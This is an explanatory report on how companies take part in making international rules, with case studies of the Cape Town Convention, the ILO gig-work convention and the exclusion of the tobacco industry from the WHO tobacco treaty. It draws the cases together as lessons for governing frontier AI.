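# Private Companies in Treaty and Summit Negotiations: Precedents and Their Lessons for Frontier AI

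## In what ways can a company take part in making international rules?

A treaty is an agreement under international law that binds only the states that have accepted it, called its parties. Companies cannot conclude treaties, but many treaties regulate what they make or sell. The people who know most about a product usually work for the firms that sell it, and those firms have a financial interest in the treaty's wording. Diplomats have faced this problem with cigarettes, chemical weapons, internet names, mobile phones and the gases in old refrigerators. They now face it with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a small number of companies build.

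### How states make a treaty

Treaty-making usually starts with a mandate, which is a decision by a standing body, such as the UN General Assembly or the board of a specialised agency, to open talks on a subject. The organisation's permanent staff or a committee of experts often prepares the draft. Government delegations then negotiate the text, sometimes for years, and adopt it by consensus or by vote. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Governments must first ratify the treaty, meaning formally accept it, which in many countries requires parliament's consent. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Under many treaties, the parties then meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties (COP) and settle much of what the text left open.

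A recent treaty on gig work followed this course. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the governing body of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, put the subject on the agenda in 2023. Delegates negotiated in two rounds, in 2025 and 2026, and the agency's annual conference adopted the text on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Under the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), the convention will bind only the members that ratify it.

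A summit declaration skips most of the steps in making a treaty. Leaders or ministers agree on a statement and publish it. No parliament ratifies it and courts usually cannot enforce it, so it works through reputation and any follow-up it prompts. Because it creates no legal duties, the hosts can also invite companies to sign.

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or lets laboratories test them in the same way. Committees that often include company engineers write these standards, which gain force through use. The legal scholar Ayelet Berman points out in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* that national regulators and private firms often adopt international standards. A standard can therefore change practice in countries that did not help write it.

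### From exclusion to a vote

A company's weakest position is to have no role at all. Under the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), the World Health Organization (WHO) does not engage with the arms industry, the tobacco industry or those who further the tobacco industry's interests. The tobacco treaty has its own firewall, a set of rules that keeps the industry out of making the policy that regulates it.

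A company may instead take part in a hearing. At a WHO hearing, participants present evidence and answer questions but do not debate. The WHO's rules call for it to invite all interested bodies on the same basis and publish their positions where possible.

An observer attends the negotiation and may sometimes speak, but has no vote. The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, is generous to observers. Susan Block-Lieb, a law professor who watched its insolvency talks for about twenty years, described the room in *Who Governs the Global Commons* (2026), by Durkee, Block-Lieb and colleagues. States sit in front, and other organisations, including the International Chamber of Commerce, sit at the back. A company cannot attend in its own name, so its people have to come with an association or a state. Block-Lieb said observers can in effect lobby in the room, though in the open. Smaller expert meetings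 elsewhere were less transparent, and she thought only some state delegates understood this.

Company staff can also join the delegation a government sends to negotiations, where they speak for the country. *Privatizing International Governance* (Durkee, 2022) cites a *New York Times* report that private entities with "huge financial stakes in commercial shipping" serve on delegations to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

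Governments also consult companies as expert advisers outside the formal negotiations. During the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific-rim countries, negotiators kept the drafts secret but let about 700 "cleared advisers" read them and suggest changes. Most of these advisers were corporate lobbyists, according to a press report quoted in the law professor Melissa Durkee's *The Business of Treaties* (2016). Senator Ron Wyden complained at the time that firms such as Halliburton and Chevron were learning details that most of Congress could not see. One common safeguard is a declaration of interest, a signed statement of an adviser's employer, funding and financial ties. It helps only if others can read it. After the swine flu pandemic, critics accused the WHO of failing to disclose that drug companies had funded scientists who worked on its pandemic guidance.

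Helping with the draft gives a company more influence, because whoever writes the first text decides what everyone else will argue about. Durkee reconstructs one such case, the Cape Town Convention of 2001, step by step. The convention governs loans secured on aircraft, railway equipment and spacecraft. A bank that finances an airliner wants to be able to seize it if the airline stops paying. Before the convention, the bank's rights depended on the law of whichever country the aircraft was in. Lenders could not know in advance which rules would apply, so loans were hard to get and relatively expensive. The convention created a single order of priority among creditors, common remedies and an international registry of claims.

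Industry worked on the Cape Town Convention from beginning to end. UNIDROIT, the intergovernmental institute in charge, drafts uniform rules of private law and would approve a new treaty only if industry and other interested sectors were likely to support it. To find out, it sent a questionnaire to about a thousand private bodies, most of them banks and businesses. Airbus and Boeing then set up the Aviation Working Group, which wrote detailed drafts of the convention and of its aircraft protocol, the companion treaty that fits the general rules to aircraft. These drafts included technical definitions of aircraft and engines. The general counsel of the airlines' trade association proposed the two-part structure and the unusual provision that a protocol may override the main convention. The working group lobbied governments to adopt the text and then to ratify it, and advised them on how to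 put it into national law. Industry also paid the lawyers who worked on the drafts, helped fund the registry's creation and helped cover South Africa's costs as host of the conference. The treaty entered into force in 2006 and had sixty-eight parties by late 2015.

Companies can also sign a finished text, though only a declaration. Companies and governments both signed the 2018 Paris Call on security in cyberspace and the 2026 Paris Call on AI.

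The highest formal standing is a vote, which business has at the International Labour Organization (ILO). Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes individually. The government must choose the last two in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, so the employers' delegate represents more than one firm. Under the ILO constitution, if a country names only one of these two delegates, that delegate may attend and speak but not vote.

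A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to be adopted. If every seat is filled and every delegate votes, employers hold a quarter of the votes. To block a convention, they would need about one government delegate in six to join them. The gig work convention drew only eight votes against, so at most eight employers' delegates voted against it. Some of the resistance came from governments. A news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers* lists Britain and India among the abstentions, and the United States told delegates that it did not support a prescriptive binding convention in fast-evolving areas of the economy. In *ILC114* (2026), its closing statement to the drafting committee, the European Union regretted that the three-sided procedure had not reflected "tripartism and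 social dialogue as we know it".

This order is based on formal standing, which may not match influence. Airbus and Boeing had no vote on the Cape Town Convention, but they shaped far more of its text than one employers' delegate among hundreds is likely to shape at the ILO.

### Two tests: expertise and capture

Any of these arrangements can succeed or fail on two counts. One is expertise, meaning whether the negotiators got knowledge they lacked and whether someone without a stake in the outcome could check it. Berman describes how products grow more complex and change quickly, so regulators cannot keep up and turn to the industry. When officials depend on one side for their facts, the rule tends to favour that side. Berman calls this information capture, and it usually involves no bribery or lawbreaking. The WHO's rules offer a partial remedy. Companies and other outside bodies may supply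 technical knowledge, but the WHO has to analyse it independently before it counts as evidence.

The other test is capture, which means that a rule moved both toward the companies' interests and away from its stated aim. The Cape Town Convention plainly served Airbus and Boeing, because cheaper credit helps sell aircraft. But easier finance was also the treaty's declared purpose, and researchers at INSEAD and New York University expected gains of several billion dollars a year, spread among airlines, manufacturers, their employees and their customers. This makes it a favorable case for company participation. The evidence on expertise is a little less clear. The official drafters called the industry's drafts "of inestimable value", and there is no reason to doubt them. But Durkee's evidence that industry served as a neutral go-between for countries with different legal traditions is an interview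 with the industry working group's own secretary general.

Company participation raises harder problems when companies' profits conflict with the purpose of the rules. In Berman's example from medicine, drug regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan write standards for approving new medicines together with the trade associations of the patent-drug industry. Regulators have since applied the same demanding standards to generic copies, for which, Berman reports, experts consider them unnecessary. The cost falls on generic manufacturers, who were not represented when the standards were written. She calls this one-sided participation representational capture. Another of her examples is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards. Its members argued for twenty years over labels for genetically modified food, and Berman writes that the delay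 "plausibly reflects" the power of the biotechnology and food industries.

Company representatives at a negotiation plausibly influence the resulting rule, but counting them doesn't prove it, because no one can observe what the rule would have been without them. In the shipping case, Durkee pairs the presence of shipping interests on national delegations with a newspaper's finding that the maritime agency repeatedly delayed and watered down climate rules. This suggests influence, but governments with large merchant fleets might have resisted expensive rules anyway. Researchers can get closer by comparing successive drafts with what companies asked for, or by reading internal company papers that have become public, though the results are still estimates.

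### Who controls the door

Companies have gained more access to international organisations since the Cold War. After the Second World War the UN dealt mainly with states. Durkee writes in her 2022 paper that during the Cold War international organisations had to stay neutral toward business because the great powers held rival economic ideologies. They opened up in the 1990s. In *Democratic Memberships in International Organizations*, Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito (2016) estimate that 56 percent of international organisations offered some access to "transnational actors" in 1990 and more than 90 percent did in 2010. That category includes campaign groups, foundations and scientific bodies as well as companies, so the figure does not measure corporate access alone, and it does not measure influence. Still, Durkee's 2017 essay *Industry Lobbying and Interest Blind Access Norms at International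 Organizations* describes how most organisations admit business and public-interest groups on equal terms. Even so, Berman reports that industry observers at Codex vastly outnumber consumer representatives.

Companies have gained access to international rule-making, but the law professor Kristina Daugirdas argued in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026) that power has not moved with it. Private actors take part only when states let them, and states can change their minds. She argues that states are in control in practice as well as in law. Her main example is the WHO. By 2012 the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation had become its second-largest contributor, behind only the United States, and had earmarked nearly all of the money for projects of its own choosing. Developing countries led the push for rules, which produced the WHO's 2016 framework for engaging with non-state actors.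 The framework bars engagement with the tobacco and arms industries and stops the WHO from taking staff on loan from companies. International business associations may attend the WHO's governing meetings if its board admits them, but they cannot vote and must declare their delegates' affiliations. The framework was still in force in 2026.

Daugirdas finds states reasserting control elsewhere too. Accounting bodies from ten countries founded the International Accounting Standards Board as a private organisation, but after more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards, criticism led to the creation of a state-controlled board to monitor it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the limits Anthropic had placed on the use of its models. Daugirdas expects more of this as the number of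 autocracies grows, because they tend to distrust private participation. That forecast is less certain than the rest of her argument, as she partly concedes, since authoritarian governments often object less to businesses than to campaigners. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, also found that the mix of democracies and autocracies is related to an organisation's design only where its remit is general, and many bodies that regulate an industry have a narrow remit.

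Others think states' control over who takes part in international lawmaking matters less than it did. Durkee argued in 2016 that businesses form coalitions across borders, address international lawmakers directly and have taken on lawmaking roles that only states used to hold, while no international law regulates their part in making treaties. Bantekas and Zhang go further in *The Creeping Privatization of International Law*, arguing that states and international courts no longer have sole say over what treaties mean because commercial actors now help interpret them. On the 2026 panel with Block-Lieb, the legal scholar Moritz Schramm said that companies cannot vote in international organisations but often sway the states where they are incorporated, and so "vote basically by proxy".

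The two camps disagree less about the facts than about which stage of rule-making counts. States adopted and ratified the Cape Town Convention, and any of them could have refused, but aircraft makers had already helped to shape its text. The WHO's experience also supports both camps. Its members tightened the rules in 2016, which supports Daugirdas, yet by Durkee's account the Gates Foundation was still the second-largest contributor in 2019. States can change the terms of entry whenever enough of them agree, but it is harder for them to do without an outsider's money or technical knowledge.

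## How were tobacco companies kept out of the tobacco treaty?

States have used their power to decide who joins treaty talks most fully against tobacco companies. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC), the first treaty negotiated under the WHO's constitution, commits its parties to measures such as restricting tobacco advertising, requiring health warnings on packs and protecting people from secondhand smoke. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, set up a negotiating body in May 1999. A working group drafted possible elements of the treaty, governments opened formal talks in Geneva in October 2000, and the Assembly adopted the text on 21 May 2003. The convention entered into force on 27 February 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an advocacy group.

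Cigarette makers were excluded from the treaty talks, in large part because of what was in their internal files, which American lawsuits had forced them to make public.

### The companies' own files

Minnesota sued the tobacco companies and settled in 1998. That case and others put millions of pages of confidential company papers into public depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, and onto the web. In the summer of 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, the WHO's director-general, learned from an internal report that the papers contained signs of the companies trying to obstruct its work on tobacco. She appointed four outside experts, led by Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's public health office. Their researchers searched the files from January to June 2000 and found more than 700 relevant documents.

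WHO published the experts' findings as *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000). In November 1988, senior Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan that listed 26 threats to their business, with the WHO's tobacco programme first. To counter the programme, the company used business associations, its own food subsidiaries and institutes that looked independent. A British American Tobacco (BAT) paper from the same year described the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which claims to speak for farmers, as a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO".

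A tobacco industry research body wanted to keep a family of fungicides on the market. It paid a former WHO pesticide official nearly $100,000 over about two years while he reviewed pesticides at the WHO and advised the UN panel that sets safe limits for them. Neither the WHO nor the panel was told who was paying him. In 1993 the panel set a safe limit for a breakdown product of the fungicides. The limit agreed with his reports but not with the US Environmental Protection Agency's conclusions. Zeltner's group could not tell whether he had changed the outcome, because the panel had kept too few records of how it reached its decision.

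The experts also reported that some of the companies' efforts failed. The companies spent millions of dollars trying to influence an international study of passive smoking and lung cancer, apparently without changing its results or analysis. But they did persuade journalists around the world to report, wrongly, that the study showed no added risk.

Philip Morris and BAT denied the accusations. According to NNBW's wire report *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*, they said that the WHO had misrepresented their past activities and that they now hoped to work with it constructively. The papers are strong evidence of what the companies intended, since their staff and consultants wrote them for internal use, but weaker evidence of what the companies achieved, because people reporting to their superiors tend to claim success.

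The report had quick effects. That December, the WHO (2000) told its executive board that outside experts, consultants and advisers would now have to sign a declaration of interest before being appointed. The report had also recommended that member states discuss whether their own delegates had ties to tobacco companies. In 2001 the World Health Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution citing the finding that the industry had operated for years with the "express intention of subverting" governments' and the WHO's work against tobacco.

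### Two days of hearings

The companies' only formal channel into the negotiation was a public hearing in Geneva on 12 and 13 October 2000, just before the first session. The WHO received 514 written submissions, and representatives of 144 organisations testified. Tobacco firms and health groups appeared on the same terms. Outside the hearing room, Philip Morris and BAT each said that nicotine is addictive and that smoking causes disease, as Health-e News' *Tobacco companies declare* (2000) reported. Philip Morris also said it favoured global regulation of the industry but defended its freedom to sell cigarettes, according to an Associated Press story carried by News On 6 (2000). Most of the tobacco companies at the hearing opposed a single global rule, citing national sovereignty and the merits of self-regulation.

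Three days after the hearing, delegations from 148 member states began negotiating without the companies. The European Community, nine other intergovernmental organisations and 25 non-governmental organisations sent observers. Campaigners had also asked for a larger role, but some governments preferred to keep the WHO's existing rules, and the negotiators agreed only to look for ways to handle applications faster.

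The WHO still sought information from the companies, though they were shut out of the negotiation. In the same week as the hearing, a WHO scientific committee on tobacco products invited selected companies to explain how they modified cigarettes and what they were doing to reduce the harm. The committee could use the answers in its advice to the WHO without giving the companies any say in the treaty.

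### The indirect routes

The litigation archive also holds papers on how the companies fought the treaty. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, searched it between May 2008 and February 2009, in English and also in German because Germany was reputed to be an ally of the industry. They reviewed more than 4,500 documents, judged 1,366 relevant and sorted these by the arguments the companies used and how they spread them. The article draws on 119 of the documents, 84 of them from BAT, so it describes BAT's campaign better than those of other companies. The researchers compared their findings with 34 earlier studies of the industry's conduct.

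Researchers found eight arguments against the treaty in the company papers. Several attacked the WHO itself. The companies said the organisation had no mandate to write such a treaty, was trampling on national sovereignty and was breaking the principles of good governance by failing to consult the industry. BAT kept questioning the mandate even after two legal analyses it had commissioned accepted that the WHO had the authority. The companies also predicted economic damage, especially in tobacco-growing countries, although the World Bank had concluded in 1999 that such fears were largely unfounded. They claimed that the treaty would conflict with trade law, but in 2002 the WHO and the World Trade Organization jointly found that none of the proposals was inherently inconsistent with trade rules.

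The companies told poorer countries that smoking was a rich country's worry that drew money away from malnutrition and infectious disease. They offered voluntary codes and good works as an alternative to binding rules. They warned other industries that the treaty would set a precedent for regulating them. The earlier studies identified six more arguments, such as the claim that cigarettes are a legal product like any other.

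The papers also showed five tactics: lobbying delegations and politicians, hiring scientists, recruiting allies, placing articles in the press, and calling for more consultation. BAT worried about the pace of the talks and discussed with other companies how to slow them down. Requests for an economic impact assessment, more evidence or another round of consultation could all cause delay. Negotiators on any technical subject face the same difficulty, because they cannot easily tell whether a request for more evidence is sincere or meant to delay the talks.

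The companies had no seat in the negotiations, so they sought support from delegates who did. A consultancy working for Philip Morris sorted governments into leaders, supporters, swing states and states likely to veto or weaken the treaty, and the companies concentrated on those most open to their case. Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia seem to have become their most useful allies. Russia and Turkey both opposed letting the convention override conflicting trade agreements.

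The companies encouraged economic, justice and trade ministries to take part alongside health ministries, hoping that disputes between departments would lead to weaker, voluntary rules. They thought this had worked in Britain, Germany and Japan. The choice of lead department can therefore matter a lot. In the United States, the State Department delegated the lead to the health department, according to the Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health's *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000).

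Three kinds of organisation offered other ways in:

- **The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC).** BAT's chairman, Martin Broughton, joined the governing body of its British branch in 1999. BAT valued the ICC as "a neutral platform" and hoped it would monitor the talks and report back. In April 2001 Broughton met its secretary general and tried to persuade the ICC to seek consultative status at the UN so that it could represent business at the negotiations.
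- **Growers' associations.** In 1999 a BAT manager wrote that the International Tobacco Growers' Association was supposed to work for the company "at extreme arms length" while BAT made sure it was in the driver's seat. BAT hoped the association would persuade member states to ask for an economic impact assessment, which would delay the treaty.
- **The International Organization for Standardization (ISO).** This body publishes technical standards and could attend the negotiations. Its representative there was a former employee of Imperial Tobacco, and the companies regarded ISO as a valuable source of information and access.

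BAT also reported that several UN agencies had voiced concerns at the first session, and that the Food and Agriculture Organization seemed "particularly annoyed" with the WHO.

Weishaar and colleagues found no evidence that the companies' delaying tactics were particularly successful, and concluded that their arguments may not have substantially undermined the convention. However, the archive holds comparatively few papers from this period, and private conversations with friendly delegations are especially unlikely to leave a record.

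### The firewall

The negotiators wrote a defence against these methods into Article 5.3 of the treaty. When parties make and carry out public health policies on tobacco, they "shall act to protect these policies" from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in line with their national law.

The article covers both making and carrying out policy, so it applies to the drafting of a law and to its enforcement years later. The word "shall" creates a binding duty, but the article doesn't specify what a government must do, and it doesn't ban meetings with the industry. "Other vested interests" is broad enough to include a growers' association or an institute that a cigarette maker funds. The reference to national law gives governments some room, so a country whose laws entitle businesses to comment on new regulations can still hear them.

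In 2008, the Conference of the Parties adopted WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which set out the details. The guidelines encourage parties to follow their recommendations as far as national law allows. They assume that cigarette makers and health ministries want opposite things and that this conflict is "irreconcilable", because the industry's product is addictive and kills people. If that is true, an industry adviser cannot help a health ministry reduce smoking without harming his employer, and the two sides have no middle position to negotiate toward.

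BAT had objected during the negotiations that leaving the industry out was an "unprecedented failure to consult" and neglected some expert opinion. The objection has some force, since manufacturers know more than anyone else about how they make cigarettes. The guidelines address it by treating manufacturers as regulated companies with a duty to disclose information, not as advisers who can choose what to tell governments and propose what to do about it. Governments should require the industry to report regularly on its production, market share, marketing spending, revenues, lobbying and political contributions. They should also penalise false or misleading reports and give the public access to a wide range of information on the industry's activities.

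Under the guidelines, officials should deal with the industry only when and as far as is "strictly necessary" to regulate it effectively, and in public where possible. Governments should accept no partnerships with the industry, no voluntary codes in place of law and no legislation that it has drafted or helped to draft. That last rule would have prevented aircraft makers from helping to write the Cape Town Convention as they did. Nobody employed by the industry should sit on a government committee that sets tobacco policy. The guidelines apply to every branch of government that can affect tobacco policy, including trade ministries.

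Two recommendations cover the treaty's own meetings. Under recommendation 4.9, governments should not put industry employees, or the staff of any entity working to further the industry's interests, on their delegations to the COP or its subsidiary bodies. Recommendation 8.3 extends this to managers of state-owned cigarette companies, who might otherwise qualify because they are in a sense public officials.

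### Declarations of interest

Each government had to apply the two recommendations to itself, and companies kept finding ways around them. At the 2018 session, a Kenyan delegate recalled that tobacco companies had written to the head of Kenya's foreign ministry during the 2012 conference. They asked him to stop the country's delegates from taking positions on taxation that, the companies said, departed from what Kenyan ministries had agreed. The delegation stopped speaking up. *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics* (Ravelo, 2018) reports this episode and also that industry representatives had entered earlier meetings with public badges, some borrowed from official delegations. The parties responded by closing sessions to the public and the press.

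At the 2016 session in New Delhi, governments could not agree on measures to deny delegates access, or on whether state representatives should have to sign declarations of interest. The COP's steering group then consulted the governments that had disagreed and proposed a compromise to the 2018 session in *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (WHO FCTC, 2018). On the proposed form, delegates would declare that they had not worked for the tobacco industry in the past five years and had no professional relationship with it or funding from it, apart from dealings that officials needed to have with companies in order to regulate them. The form would be voluntary for state delegates and intergovernmental organisations but mandatory for non-governmental organisations.

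Some governments wanted to require every delegation to declare. Stella Bialous, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and the session's spokesperson, told Ravelo that a voluntary rule was easier to agree on because the parties usually decide by consensus.

The final decision of October 2018 binds governments only slightly more than the draft did. According to Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*, a party naming its representatives must state that it has observed Article 5.3 and "has been mindful of" recommendations 4.9 and 8.3. It may do so in any format, including a line in a letter. Individual declarations by its delegates remain optional, and *Maximizing transparency and tobacco industry accountability*, by Corporate Accountability, a campaign group that pressed for the decision, offers governments a sample form. Observer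 organisations, journalists and members of the public, however, must file declarations.

A government could be "mindful of" a recommendation and still not follow it, and its statement about its delegation is self-reported. The delegates who decide what the treaty's rules mean have the lightest duties, and people without a vote have the strictest. Peer pressure has partly compensated for this. According to Corporate Accountability's *Parties should submit Declaration-of-Interest forms to protect against industry interference*, by the 2024 session delegations from three regions (Africa, the Americas and South-East Asia) were urging the rest of the world to file declarations as they had.

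At the same 2018 session, the parties also tightened the rules for admitting observers. They adopted criteria for judging applications because a growing number were coming from the industry and its front groups, according to WHO's *Strengthening synergies between the World Health Assembly and the Conference*.

### Contact that is "strictly necessary"

Some tobacco rules cannot work without the manufacturers. In 2012 the parties adopted a separate treaty to fight smuggling, the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products. Its tracking and tracing regime lets authorities follow tobacco products from the factory through the chain of sale. This requires marking the packs on production lines that the manufacturers own.

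The protocol allows for this but limits it. Authorities running the regime may deal with the industry "only to the extent strictly necessary" to carry it out. That limit was a recommendation in 2008 but is binding here. A government may not delegate its duties under the protocol to the industry, so it cannot let manufacturers run the tracking system for it. It may make the industry pay the costs, and it must make any dealings with the industry as transparent as possible.

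The protocol does not list which contacts with the industry are necessary, so officials must judge each case. Agreeing on where to put a marking machine on a packing line would presumably count as necessary. Considering a company's proposal for the whole system would be harder to justify, and in 2016 the COP urged parties not to consider industry proposals or assistance on tracking and tracing beyond what was strictly necessary.

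### A ministry needs to know what is in a cigarette

A health ministry that wants to limit the nicotine and additives in cigarettes may need manufacturers to tell it what their brands contain. Under guidelines on product regulation that the COP adopted in 2010, the ministry should require manufacturers and importers to report the design features of their products at fixed intervals, including the results of their own tests where appropriate. It can also demand data on the contents of the cigarettes and on their emissions, the substances in the smoke. These guidelines are also recommendations, so the ministry first needs a national law that lets it require this information.

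A company may claim that its recipe is a trade secret. The ministry should not accept this as a reason to withhold contents or emissions data from the government. The claim can still limit what the public sees, because the 2008 guidelines do not override legal protection for trade secrets. Officials would then read the full recipe and publish as much of it as national law permits.

The ministry should check the company's figures. It can buy packs in shops and send them to a laboratory. The laboratory should be governmental or independent, and the industry should not control it directly or indirectly. If the laboratory finds more nicotine than the company reported, the ministry can ask the company for an explanation and, if the report was false or misleading, impose a penalty.

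Perhaps the two laboratories used different methods. In that case the ministry has good reason to meet the company's chemists, since it cannot regulate nicotine until it knows how to measure it. It should announce the meeting, discuss only measurement and publish a record of what everyone said.

The company might then offer to lend one of its chemists to the ministry's advisory committee, send a draft regulation, adopt a voluntary nicotine limit if the ministry drops the binding one, or pay for new laboratory equipment. The ministry should refuse all of these offers, however good the chemist or the draft. The company can still criticise the proposed limit at a public hearing, where health groups can respond. When the COP next discusses the contents of cigarettes, the ministry can send its own chemist with the data it has collected. The company's chemist should not be on the delegation, even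 if the state owns the company.

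## What did keeping the tobacco industry out achieve, and what did it cost?

Governments kept cigarette makers out of the treaty talks so they could agree on rules that would reduce smoking. Two research teams have tested whether the treaty as a whole reduced smoking, and they reached different conclusions.

### Did people smoke less?

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, studied cigarette consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries where more than 95 percent of the world's cigarettes are smoked. Consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so the team tested whether it fell faster after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. They first fitted a trend to the years before adoption and checked whether it shifted or bent afterwards (interrupted time series analysis), and found no significant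 change. They then predicted each country's consumption from data on its economy, politics, tobacco industry and human development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, a difference well within the margin of error.

The worldwide average combines opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. The team suggested that companies may have moved their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker rules. Rising incomes, which make cigarettes easier to afford, could also explain part of the difference.

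Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, counted smokers instead of cigarettes. They compared the ten years before and after ratification in 170 countries, leaving out China, where state-owned companies sell most of the tobacco. They studied people under 25, because most smokers start by that age, and people aged 45 to 59, because most smokers who ever quit have done so by then. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trend implied, a drop of 15.5 percent, and 2 million more of the older group had quit. The estimate for young smokers is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 million to 47.6 million. In the 23 countries that also raised the tax share of the cigarette price by at least ten percentage points, the number of young smokers fell 28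 percent below trend, compared with about 12 percent elsewhere.

Paraje and colleagues fault the earlier study for using 2003 as the turning point, when only five countries had ratified. That can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Hoffman's team also ran the test from the year the treaty became binding in each country and got much the same result. The difference in what each team measured probably matters more. If fewer teenagers take up smoking while older smokers with rising incomes buy more cigarettes, both results can be true. The teams also used different data. Hoffman's team avoided smoothed estimates because smoothing can hide a sudden change. Paraje's team used a dataset that fills the gaps between surveys by modelling, although they got similar results from the 65 countries with the most surveys.

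The studies also conflict on where the treaty worked. Hoffman's team found the gains in rich countries. Paraje's team found that youth smoking fell most in the poorest countries, while its earlier decline slowed in rich ones. The treaty probably kept some young people from starting to smoke, but nobody has shown that it cut global cigarette consumption.

Neither study can isolate the effect of the firewall, because both treat the treaty as a single event, and governments that ratified it took on Article 5.3 together with its other duties. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to compare countries that kept the industry at a distance with similar countries that did not, which would require a good measure of how well each country did so.

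### How well governments apply it

The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*, from the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control, comes closest to such a measure. It ranks 100 countries. Scores worsened in 46 and improved in 34. Only nine countries have written Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws, and 14 keep a register of lobbyists. At least 20 governments collaborated with the industry, for example on training or action against smuggling. Ministers and members of parliament accepted sponsored visits to company sites, most often a Philip Morris International facility in Switzerland. The three lowest-ranked countries, the Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States, are not parties to the treaty.

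New Zealand fell from second place in the index in 2023 to 53rd, the largest deterioration of any country. According to RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025), the main causes were the repeal of laws that would have removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes and banned sales to anyone born after 2009, a 50 percent tax cut on heated tobacco products, and the movement of staff between politics and lobbying. Treasury officials had warned that the tax cut would mostly benefit Philip Morris, which had a monopoly on heated tobacco products in New Zealand. Casey Costello, the associate health minister, called the index "ridiculous". She pointed out that 6.9 percent of New Zealanders smoked, compared with about 17 percent of people in top-ranked Brunei, and said the industry had no part in the government's smoking policies.

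Her comparison doesn't show that the industry lacked influence, because a country's smoking rate reflects decades of policy and the index covered only two years. But the index has a weakness, because campaign groups do the scoring and count policies they dislike as evidence of interference. New Zealand's section was produced by its Cancer Society, which objected to the repeal. A minister who cuts a tax because she believes it will help smokers switch worsens her country's score, whether or not a company persuaded her.

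A later study also casts doubt on the 2023 ranking. Melissa-Jade Gregan and colleagues interviewed 21 politicians, officials, journalists and health experts in New Zealand and analysed government and industry documents. Gregan told Almeida (2026), in *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying*, that the guidelines set out 34 measures and the country largely applied one, a register of industry meetings at the health ministry and the customs service. Politicians decided whether to meet companies based on how it would look in the media. If this is right, New Zealand came second in the world with almost none of the recommended measures in place. Its ranking rested on the policies of the government of the day, which a new government could change quickly.

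### Lobbying before the conference

The rules on delegations keep company staff out of the conference hall, but governments usually settle their positions at home beforehand. Before the November 2025 session of the Conference of the Parties in Geneva, Honduras's foreign ministry met with the private sector to coordinate the country's position. British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and a Philip Morris subsidiary attended, and the government said it would accept contributions from companies until 20 September. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* draws this account from the Honduran government's own website.

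In Brazil the industry union SindiTabaco urged the national commission for the treaty to consider the 138,000 farmers who grow tobacco. A group of Brazilian legislators and industry representatives travelled to Geneva. They could not enter the sessions, so they met several times with Brazil's ambassador there. This lobbying seems to have had limited effect on the Brazilian delegation, which proposed the stricter of two rival drafts on e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products. Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed the other, which was closer to the industry's position. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, reports that after hours of debate delegates could not agree and put the question off until 2027.

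A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters also failed. The decision on the environment (WHO FCTC, 2025) only invites governments to consider "comprehensive regulatory options" for product components. Because the parties usually decide by consensus, a few unconvinced governments can stop a proposal. A company can therefore block one from outside the talks by winning over a handful of ministries, although some governments have their own reasons to resist, such as farmers' votes and tax revenue.

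Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation, complained about who was on the delegations and called the situation "a bit out of control". The campaign group ASH agreed in its *COP11 Synopsis* (2025) that some parties were friendly to the industry or "infiltrated" by it. Neither named the governments concerned. ASH also reported that the session had adopted all of ASH's priorities, on liability, the environment and new control measures, though none of those decisions binds governments to act.

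### The price in expertise

Any drawback of excluding the manufacturers should be easiest to see in the rules on what cigarettes contain. The parties called their 2010 guidelines on contents and disclosure partial because some sections were unfinished. They expanded the guidelines in 2012 and 2016, then suspended the working group in 2018. They had also asked for guidance on addictiveness and toxicity. WHO FCTC's *Regulation of contents and disclosure of tobacco products* (2025) reports that many governments then wanted an expert group to gather the missing science, while others wanted the old working group back. The governments could not agree, and the conference's steering group proposed postponing the choice.

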